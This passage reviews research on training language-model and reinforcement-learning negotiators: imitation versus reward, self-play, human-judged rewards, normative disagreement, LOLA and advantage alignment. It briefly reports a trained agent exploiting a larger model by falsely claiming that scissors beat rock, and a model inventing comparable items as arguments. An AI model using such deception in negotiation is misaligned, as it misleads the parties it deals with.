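The bonus agent never learned from the fuller data, directly or through its partner. It also had not encountered the expert before the test, whereas the guided agent had trained with a partner that was learning to imitate that expert. Some of the guided agent's success may therefore come from familiarity with the test partner. The human study could have avoided this problem, but its participants did not face the bonus agent.

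The bonus agent had an advantage of its own, since its reward depended on both sides' private values. When those values are unavailable, a method that needs only sensible replies from someone would be much easier to use. This is a good practical reason to use guidance, but it doesn't show that guidance would perform better if both methods were available.

Two further experiments would have helped, one training the bonus agent against the partner that the guided method produced, and the other training an ordinary own-gain agent against the expert from the start. If the own-gain agent did as well as the guided one, the novelty scores and repeated retraining would have added nothing beyond a better opponent. Chawla and colleagues' results with different partners make this a serious possibility.

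### Imitating one's own successes

Demonstrations can also come from the learner itself. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 play 500 games of Deal or No Deal against itself. They kept each side's dialogue if its reward was above average, fine-tuned the model on the dialogues they kept, and repeated the cycle up to ten times. The model learns by imitation, but the reward determines which dialogues it imitates. Unlike REINFORCE, this method doesn't push the model away from bad dialogues, and it gives a dialogue just above the average the same weight as a perfect one.

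If a player scores X and its partner scores Y, the player's reward is X + λY. Setting λ to 0 gives the own-gain reward, setting it to 1 gives the joint reward, and setting it to −1 makes the game strictly competitive. Suppose Alice and Bob make their recorded deal, (8, 0), when the average score is 5.5 per player. With the own-gain reward, the model learns from Alice's side of the conversation and discards Bob's. With the joint reward, it discards both sides because the deal's total of 8 is below the average total of 11.

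The untrained model reached agreement with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games. It often failed because it invented items or submitted proposals that contradicted the conversation. Training it on its own gain raised its average score from 0.4 to 5.8 points with a copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. Training it on the joint reward raised the pair's combined score from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people.

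The choice of reward accounts for little of these gains. Two own-gain copies average 5.8 points each, or 11.6 together, which is half a point less than the joint-reward pair. The rewards differed much more in how often they led to efficient deals. The table shows the models after ten rounds. Its last column is the efficient share divided by the agreement rate.

| Reward | Partner | Agreement rate | Efficient, of all | Efficient, of agreements |
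|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | its copy | 96.4% | 46.0% | 48% |
| Own gain | people | 76.5% | 49.0% | 64% |
| Joint | its copy | 91.0% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Joint | people | 64.0% | 38.0% | 59% |

When the model trained on the joint reward bargained with a copy of itself, nearly all of its deals were efficient, but with people it made fewer efficient deals than the own-gain model. People had a reason to cooperate, since they earned 20 cents for each joint point in the cooperative game. Part of the problem was that joint-reward dialogues grew longer during training, with the models often listing their exact values, and people sometimes didn't read the long messages to the end.

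The score of 11.6 with people must also come from an earlier round. The best possible joint score averages 15, so a model that reaches agreement 64% of the time can average at most 9.6. Liao and colleagues report that scores with people peaked and then declined before the tenth round, so further training on the joint reward made the model worse with people.

They attribute most of the improvement to completing more games rather than bargaining better. In the own-gain games with people, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29 across all games, but −0.04 when they excluded failed games. Strict competition worked worst, as the models learned to reach agreements with their copies but did not improve in 100 games against GPT-4. The strictly competitive reward is a player's lead over its opponent, so a player who is behind can increase it by walking away.

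The same study compares a reward with demonstrations more directly than most studies do. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 of the original human games, excluding those that scored zero, and in some cases then added self-play. The table gives the model's own points.

| Training | With its copy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered self-play alone | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 300 human games | 5.3 | 4.8 |
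| 300 human games, then two rounds of self-play | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Training on three hundred demonstrations worked about as well in games with people as training on several thousand games of self-play, and combining the two worked best. A third round lowered the score with people to 5.5. For a model that mainly needs to learn the rules, a few good examples seem to be more efficient than self-play.

The choice of demonstrations also matters. GPT-4 averaged 8.8 joint points when it played the cooperative game with itself. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned only on GPT-4's games that scored above zero, averaged 11.3. It probably did better than GPT-4 because its training data excluded GPT-4's failed games.

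### People as judges

Examples can define an agent's reward instead of showing it what to do. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, a user gives GPT-3 a few example negotiations, says whether each shows the desired behaviour, and briefly explains why. GPT-3 then classifies each practice negotiation, and the learning agent receives a reward of 1 if it is classified as showing that behaviour and 0 otherwise.

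Three labelled examples were enough to train recognisably different negotiators in Deal or No Deal. The agent trained to be competitive finished 2.92 points ahead of its partner on average and agreed 88% of the time, while the one trained to be a pushover finished 2.95 points behind and always agreed. Across four styles, agents met the definition of their intended style in 80% of tests. The rate was 84% for agents trained on the exact definition and 33% for agents whose reward came from a small model trained on the same three examples.

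The researchers tested efficiency and fairness separately, in four simple games with four outcomes each, giving GPT-3 the name of the objective and no examples. The trained agents always chose a correct outcome when the objective was the highest total payoff or equal payoffs, but did so only 75% of the time for Pareto efficiency or the highest minimum payoff. An agent needs to learn only one correct outcome, so it can succeed even when GPT-3 overlooks others. Shuffling the payoffs made GPT-3's judgements less accurate for most objectives, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised the standard versions of these games. Today's models would surely do better on such small payoff tables.

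Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, used human judgements to build a score for buyers. They showed 180 people pairs of negotiations between language models, asked which was better, and fitted the weights in

score = 1.01 × surplus + 0.88 × power + 1.10 × match

"Surplus" is the buyer's share of the gap between its maximum price and the seller's cost. "Power" is how far the price fell from the seller's first demand, as a fraction of the largest possible fall. "Match" measures how closely the purchase resembles what the buyer wanted. Suppose a lamp costs the seller $60, the buyer will pay up to $100 and the seller first asks $120. If the buyer gets the lamp it wanted, the score is about 2.6 at a price of $70 and 1.8 at $90.

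The score predicted people's choices better than profit alone, but it leaves out the seller's payoff. For a given product, the buyer can raise it only by paying less. Six recent models that received the score as guidance in their prompts raised their average score from 1.58 to 1.75 when bargaining over one product, while their deal rate barely changed (96.4% to 96.6%). Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from lower prices, at the sellers' expense.

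Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters on the dialogues people preferred. With one product, the model's score rose only from 1.325 to 1.332. With several to choose from, its score rose from 0.986 to 1.459, and its deal rate from 65.3% to 93.1%. Failed negotiations appear to count as 0 in these averages. If so, the extra deals alone account for almost nine tenths of the gain. Those deals may well have helped sellers too, but the researchers measured only the buyer's side.

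### What imitation adds to reinforcement

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a move the agent never tries. Hua and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation. They used reinforcement learning from the start in four of them, including Deal or No Deal and the camping game CaSiNo, but began with imitation in the two price negotiations. In one of these, based on Craigslist listings, reinforcement learning alone had failed because the model almost never opened with a low offer.

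The table shows the Craigslist buyer's average offers, on a scale where 0 is its private target price and 1 is the listing price.

| Stage | First offer | Second | Fourth | Openings below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3% |
| Imitation | −1.21 | −0.30 | −0.06 | 71% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | −1.48 | −0.73 | 0.01 | 78% |

The model learned to open with a low offer through imitation, and to concede more slowly afterwards through reinforcement learning. For an item listed at $275, with a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The fully trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

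Imitation also reduced the share of the buyer's messages that revealed its target from 52.7% to 1.0%. Mentions of market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The demonstrations had taught the model the form of a persuasive argument, but it had no information about comparable items and invented some of them.

Imitation was less useful in the two games about dividing items. On CaSiNo, the untrained model conceded too much in 17.3% of games. Reinforcement lowered this to 13.6%, but imitation raised it to 29.4%, evidently because the model learned from the demonstrations how to concede but not when to stop. On Deal or No Deal, the model failed to reach agreement in 4.5% of games after imitation and 0.5% after reinforcement.

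Adding reasoning to the demonstrations helped somewhat. Hua and colleagues had GPT-5.2 record, with each move, an estimate of what its partner valued and a prediction of how the partner would respond. Across four kinds of negotiation, the small model averaged 0.454 before training, 0.500 after imitating the moves alone and 0.546 after imitating both the moves and the reasoning. Telling the untrained model to reason in the same way lowered its average to 0.353. It could often infer what a partner wanted but was poor at predicting what the partner would do.

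*Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), an earlier experiment, had more success with prompting. It put demonstrations in the prompt that included explicit beliefs about the partner's values. In games of Deal or No Deal with 11 people, the model averaged 7.6 points, compared with 6.7 when the demonstrations left out those beliefs and 4.8 with plain examples. Each person played three games with each version, so each average comes from only 33 games.

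On Deal or No Deal, even the richer demonstrations barely raised the small model's score, from 0.589 to 0.596. In a separate set of tests, reinforcement learning raised it from 0.583 to 0.656, about level with GPT-5.2. But all of these scores measure how well the model did for its own side, so they don't show whether either kind of training makes deals more efficient.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

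A comparison between imitation and reward training should give both agents the same data, because demonstrations carry information about how to play. The reward-trained agent could start from an imitation model built on every dialogue available to the imitation agent, including the expert's replies. An agent can also gain information from its partner, as it did in the guided method, so both agents should train against the same partners and then be tested with partners that neither has met.

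Compute is harder to match because the methods use it differently. The guided method repeatedly retrains Bob as well as Alice, and Kwon and colleagues list the longer training time as a limitation. Filtered self-play needs 500 new games a round, whereas fine-tuning on 300 existing games needs no new ones. If a person writes the demonstrations or expert replies, those hours should count toward the budget too. A method that does better on a small budget may do worse on a larger one, so comparing whole learning curves would be better than comparing results at a single stopping point.

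Both methods should also have equal access to utilities. If reward-based training can use both sides' values, imitation should be able to use them to choose its demonstrations, for example by keeping only the human dialogues that ended in efficient deals. Imitating those dialogues would be the natural comparison for the efficiency bonus, since both would use the same yes-or-no test of each deal. None of these studies made that comparison.

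## Cooperative agents trained separately

Tests with unfamiliar partners matter most for agents that are meant to cooperate, because such agents can look flawless when paired with copies of themselves. Suppose two firms train agents for the version of Alice and Bob's game in which Alice's values are four times as large. Alice's firm rewards its agent for the sum of the two utilities, which is highest when Alice takes everything. Bob's firm rewards its agent for the smaller utility, which is highest when Bob gets the hat and two balls.

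Each firm tests its agent against a copy and sees an efficient agreement every time. When the two firms' agents meet, Alice's asks for the whole pool and Bob's asks for the hat and two balls. If neither gives way, both score 0. Greed isn't the cause, because the outcome would also be inefficient if the firms had chosen the opposite rules. Alice's agent would then ask for the books and one ball, Bob's would ask for nothing, and nobody would get the hat and two balls.

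Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this *normative disagreement* in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Each designer has chosen a defensible welfare function, but the choices are incompatible. Self-play can't reveal the problem because both copies have the same welfare function. Agents with different rewards can still reach an efficient outcome, as Sunder and colleagues' mixed pair did, but those two agents had learned together.

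### A game with two good answers

Stastny and colleagues define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of *Bach or Stravinsky*, in which two players each choose a concert without knowing the other's choice. Both want to attend the same concert, but they prefer different ones. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

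| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks Bach | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Player 1 picks Stravinsky | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

If they play repeatedly, always choosing Bach gives the highest sum, 5 points a round. Always choosing Stravinsky gives the highest minimum, 2. Choosing each concert half the time gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, 4.5. So these three reasonable welfare functions have different optima, all of them efficient.

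Neither player can gain by going to a different concert from the other. Any failure therefore comes from disagreement about where to meet, not from an attempt to cheat.

A symmetric version, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), is easier. If both players can see the same coin toss, they can let it decide, and each averages 2.5. This is optimal under every welfare function that treats the players alike. Such functions can also rule out some efficient outcomes in asymmetric games. For example, none of them ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10), since (1, 11) has both a lower total and a lower minimum payoff. But they differ on whether (4, 1) is better than (2, 2).

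### Two methods that cooperate with their copies

The researchers tested two learning methods that had already done well in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3.

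Foerster and colleagues introduced one of these methods, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* or LOLA, in 2018. An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed. A LOLA agent anticipates that the partner will learn too, and considers how its own behaviour will affect what the partner learns. The update for agent 1 is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two policies, V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The step sizes are δ and η. The first added term is the ordinary own-gain update. The other starts from the partner's expected update, which follows the slope ∇₂V₂. It measures how a change in θ₁ would redirect that update, and how much the redirection would be worth to agent 1.

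In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that answers defection with defection makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner. The partner then learns to cooperate, which benefits the agent. LOLA agents can therefore learn *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, even though each is rewarded only for its own gain.

The other method, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, builds in this kind of reciprocity. The agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximises a welfare function, and a punishment policy. It cooperates until it detects that its partner has departed from the cooperative plan, punishes for a while and then returns to cooperation. It detects a departure by comparing the reward from the partner's actual move with the reward from the planned move. Lerer and Peysakhovich's original version maximises the sum of payoffs. Stastny and colleagues let the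 designer choose any welfare function, and they used the sum in some agents and the sum minus a penalty for inequality in others.

### When separate training runs meet

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues from earlier in 2021, gives the average payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The table shows the results for tit-for-tat agents over 40 training runs.

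| Welfare functions | Trained | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the sum | together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both the sum | separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequality-averse | together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequality-averse | separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | separately | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with the same welfare function lost almost nothing by training separately, but agents with different functions got nothing, regardless of which player had which function. One kept going to hear Bach while the other kept going to hear Stravinsky. Neither was defecting by the other's standards, so the punishment policy was never triggered, and the agents had no other way to respond.

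LOLA agents from different training runs coordinated poorly, even though the same algorithm had trained them all. Pairs from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, while pairs from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much. LOLA agents aren't given a welfare function, but each run settled on its own convention. Some always chose Bach, some always chose Stravinsky, and some alternated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only obvious good outcome, agents from different runs cooperated as reliably as agents from the same run. Two firms using the same training code could therefore still produce agents that fail to coordinate in a bargaining problem.

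For a harder test, the 2021 paper adapted the *Coin Game*, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. In the ordinary version, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The cooperative solution is for each player to collect only coins of its own colour.

The asymmetric version has two kinds of coin. Both players must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, and one gains more from it. A Disagreement coin benefits only the player of its colour, who can collect it alone. The players' total reward is highest if they always collect the Cooperation coin. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

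Payoffs in different games aren't directly comparable, so Stastny and colleagues calculated a normalised score. For each welfare function under consideration, they worked out the fraction

(welfare achieved − welfare if cooperation fails) / (highest possible welfare − welfare if cooperation fails)

and kept the largest fraction. In Bach or Stravinsky, both (4, 1) and (2, 2) score 1, since each is the best outcome under one of the two functions, and a mismatch scores 0. The score doesn't favour either side of the disagreement, but it also doesn't reveal who got the better deal.

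By this measure, agents from separate runs typically still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. In the two bargaining problems, their scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The table gives the scores of separately trained tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. "Either" refers to agents that accept both welfare functions.

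| Player 1's welfare function | Player 2: sum | Player 2: inequality-averse | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The disagreement greatly lowered scores in only one arrangement of roles. When player 1 maximised the sum and player 2 was averse to inequality, they scored 0.12. With the functions exchanged, they scored 0.92, about as well as agents that agreed. A likely explanation, given the rules of the game, is that a disadvantaged player that cares about inequality will sometimes take a Disagreement coin, and a partner that maximises the sum will treat this as defection and punish it. Stastny and colleagues confirm that their agents punished some moves that were aimed at a perfectly impartial goal. If the disadvantaged player maximises the sum instead, it never takes the coin, so its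 partner has nothing to punish. Testing a pair of agents in only one arrangement of roles could therefore miss the failure.

Some choices in the experiments make the agents look better. In Bach or Stravinsky, training on the sum sometimes produced pairs that chose Stravinsky instead, and the researchers discarded them. A firm that did not know what its agent should have learned would have kept them. The researchers also selected training settings by results in self-play, which is a natural method but does not favour agents that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA almost always learned a fairly equal division, so those agents had little to disagree about.

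### Accepting more than one welfare function

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose an agent with a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one function and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following a different one from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its functions. In Bach or Stravinsky, two such agents keep picking until they match. In the experiments with this game, they failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

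In the Coin Game, flexibility raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91 when player 1 was flexible and to 0.69 when player 2 was. However, when player 1 maximised the sum, the pair scored 0.82 if player 2 did too, but only 0.69 if player 2 was willing to use either function. Perhaps the flexible agent sometimes changed functions unnecessarily. The gap may also be noise, since Stastny and colleagues argue that accepting an extra function should leave neither player worse off, and the table has no margins of error.

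The greater difficulty is that flexible agents end up accepting the terms other agents prefer. The working draft illustrates this with a simple protocol. Before playing Bach or Stravinsky, each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts. If both accept any of the same functions, they pick one of those at random. Otherwise, each follows its own default.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2: sum only | Player 2: inequality-averse only | Player 2: either |
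|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Inequality-averse only | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Either | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

If both players are flexible, their average payoffs are (3, 1.5). But player 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the sum, and player 2 can raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only the inequality-averse function. If both restrict themselves in this way, they get nothing.

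Whether an agent should insist or be flexible depends on how common flexible partners are. Suppose a partner is flexible with probability q and otherwise insists on its own favourite. Player 1 averages 4q by insisting and 3q + 2(1 − q) by being flexible, so insisting is better when q is above two thirds, and the same threshold holds for player 2. A designer therefore has more to gain from building an agent that insists when more of the other designers build flexible ones.

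In 1956, Thomas Schelling described a house buyer whose agent has no authority to pay more than $16,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000. A trained policy can work as such a commitment, because its designer fixes it before the agents meet.

Better engineering can't remove the trade-off entirely. Suppose player 1's agent favours Bach, player 2's favours Stravinsky, and neither is exploitable. In Stastny and colleagues' proof, this means that each welfare function's pair of policies is an equilibrium. When the two agents play each other, player 1 can't average more than 2, which is what it gets when both choose Stravinsky. Otherwise player 1 could profit by switching from its Stravinsky policy to its Bach policy, and the Stravinsky pair wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument,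 player 2 can't average more than 1, which is what it gets when both choose Bach. To reach both limits, the agents would have to both choose Bach in a third of the rounds, both choose Stravinsky in another third, and choose differently in the rest. They can't coordinate more often without exceeding a limit. Agents that permanently punish any departure can do much worse.

### Agreeing on a welfare function in advance

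The designers could instead agree on a welfare function themselves. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft, Clifton and Riché treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a game between designers. Each agent learns to maximise the agreed welfare function. If its partner stops doing so, the agent punishes it for a limited time and then resumes cooperation. Clifton and Riché prove that, under certain conditions, neither designer can gain by submitting a different algorithm. One condition is that each agent can check whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm.

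When agents can't check whether a partner is a cooperative learner, they have to infer it from the partner's behaviour. Clifton and Riché's agents used a statistical test of whether a cooperative learner would plausibly have made the partner's moves. Two of these agents learned to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When one of them played an ordinary learner that sought only its own gain, it punished that learner, and both ended up defecting.

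A shared welfare function can still leave ties between outcomes. Clifton and Riché broke them by adding a term to the training objective that favours more random policies. Two firms would have to agree on a detail like this as well as on the welfare function.

All of these remedies assume that the agents know each other's rewards. Stastny and colleagues' tit-for-tat agents need this knowledge in training and afterwards, because they judge a partner's move by how it affects both sides. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic. If Bob insists on the hat and two balls in Deal or No Deal, he may be following a different welfare function, valuing the balls more than Alice thinks, or being greedy. Alice should respond differently in each case, but she can't tell which it is from his demand alone.

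### Advantage alignment

Researchers have meanwhile made it easier to train agents that reciprocate. LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of settings in the network, which makes it impractical for language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reached a similar goal with a small change to the credit an agent receives for each action. Here the *advantage* of an action is how much better things turn out after it than the agent would have expected. For two agents, advantage alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

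A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t)

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, γ is the discount factor and β controls the strength of the effect. The bracket measures how well agent 1 has been doing lately, and A₂(t) is what its current action does for the partner.

Suppose β = 1, γ is close to 1, and Alice makes a concession with an advantage of −1 for her and +2 for Bob. If her earlier advantages add up to +3, the concession gets a credit of −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and she becomes more likely to repeat it. If they add up to −3, the credit is −1 − 3 × 2 = −7, and she becomes less likely to repeat it. She learns to be generous when the interaction has gone well for her and to retaliate when it hasn't.

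Advantage alignment resembles a joint reward whose weight on the partner changes with experience and can become negative. Chawla and colleagues' fair reward also has a negative weight when the agent is behind, but it compares the agent with its partner, while advantage alignment compares the agent's results with its own expectations. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that advantage alignment also works with more than two agents, by adding one term for each partner.

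*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. In one of the paper's games, Trust-and-Split, two players negotiate over ten coins. In each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange one message each, then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their demands. Both players then see the hands, so a lie in one round can have consequences in the next.

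The best plan is to tell the truth and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. Each player has the winning hand half the time in the long run, so each then averages 50 points a round. If both always demand everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5 points.

The researchers trained agents on three objectives, eight times each. The table shows the average points per round.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
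|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | own gain | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint reward | own gain | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment | joint reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage alignment | own gain | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the joint reward perform nearly perfectly in self-play, but they keep giving to a partner that gives nothing back and end up with barely a third of that partner's points. Advantage-alignment agents lose only a little to a greedy partner, although they also take some advantage of unconditionally generous ones.

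The same figures show what a designer gains by choosing each objective. When the partner uses advantage alignment, an own-gain agent gets 30.0, a joint-reward agent 37.1 and another advantage-alignment agent 41.6, so the designer does better with a cooperative objective. When the partner has a joint reward, an own-gain agent gets the most, 50.6. A second joint-reward agent would get almost as much, 49.9, and the partner would get 32 points more than it does with the own-gain agent.

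Piche and colleagues also trained new own-gain agents against frozen partners to see whether the new agents could exploit them. Against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the new agent's score rose while its partner's fell. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock, which the much larger model accepted. Against a frozen advantage-alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher.

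The training is not yet reliable. Two of the eight advantage-alignment runs ended in greedy behaviour. If those two averaged 27.5 in the table, the other six averaged about 46. A different model, Olmo 3 7B, produced malformed text in all three attempts, though the researchers did not adjust the settings for it. In another game, where the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, the agent needed practice against earlier versions of itself to succeed. Without that practice, the average score in three runs fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents get.

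These experiments also did not pair advantage-alignment agents from different runs. Each agent met only agents from runs with the same random seed, so the 41.6 is a self-play result. Trust-and-Split would also be a mild test of normative disagreement, because the two players' positions are equal in the long run and the same plan therefore maximizes the sum, the product and the minimum of their average payoffs. The experiments are good evidence that reciprocity protects a cooperative agent from exploitation. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, however, LOLA agents failed to cooperate with one another because they reciprocated according to different conventions, and advantage-alignment agents could in principle have the same problem.

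The method needs less information than Stastny and colleagues' tit-for-tat. Training uses both sides' advantages, but the trained agent sees only its own hand, the messages and the results of earlier rounds.

### Dividing things without talking

Language models might also avoid the problem by recognising the same division as the obvious one. Schelling called such solutions *focal points*. For example, two strangers who must name the same number from 1 to 100 without talking have a hundred equally good answers, but they often pick 1, 50 or 100.

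*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested this in a division game called the Bargaining Table. Two players have positions on a 9 × 9 board that also holds several disks. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk either to itself or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, its owner gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Every division without a disputed disk is efficient and has the same total, so a welfare function like the sum can't help them choose. They could use distance instead, assigning each disk to the nearer player.

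For a disk worth 10 points, let p be the probability that the other player assigns it to you. Claiming it gives you 10p − 2(1 − p) points on average, and giving it away gives you −2p, so claiming is better whenever p is above one in seven. Players who are unsure how the other will assign the disks will therefore dispute many of them. A shared rule is valuable because it removes this uncertainty.

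The researchers matched two of OpenAI's open-weight models against the recorded choices of university students. The table shows average payoffs, with the joint points added.

| Model | Instruction | Person | Model's payoff | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | 18.8 | 28.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | none | 32.0 | 28.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | be cooperative | 32.9 | 29.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | be greedy | 31.5 | 27.3 | 58.8 |

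The larger model disputed few disks and behaved much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. It earned no more than the smaller model, but the students it was matched with gained 13 points. Telling it to be greedy lowered both its payoff and theirs. The students had made their choices in an earlier experiment and could not respond to the model, so the results don't show whether a person would have taken advantage of a player that disputed so few disks.

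More reasoning did not help. With no special instruction, the two models and their human partners averaged 53.1 joint points at the lowest reasoning setting and 53.6 at the highest. Aharon and colleagues also found no benefit from more reasoning in simpler games, in which players try to pick the same answer from a list. GPT-OSS-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option. The lists were in random order, so this rule would not lead it to the same answer as a partner whose list was ordered differently.

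In those games, models from the same family matched one another's answers much more often than models from different families. Two firms may therefore coordinate more easily if they build their negotiators on the same model. People did better than the models on one of the two sets of questions, where the obvious answer depended on culture. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their agreement rate to the human level or above, but asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect.
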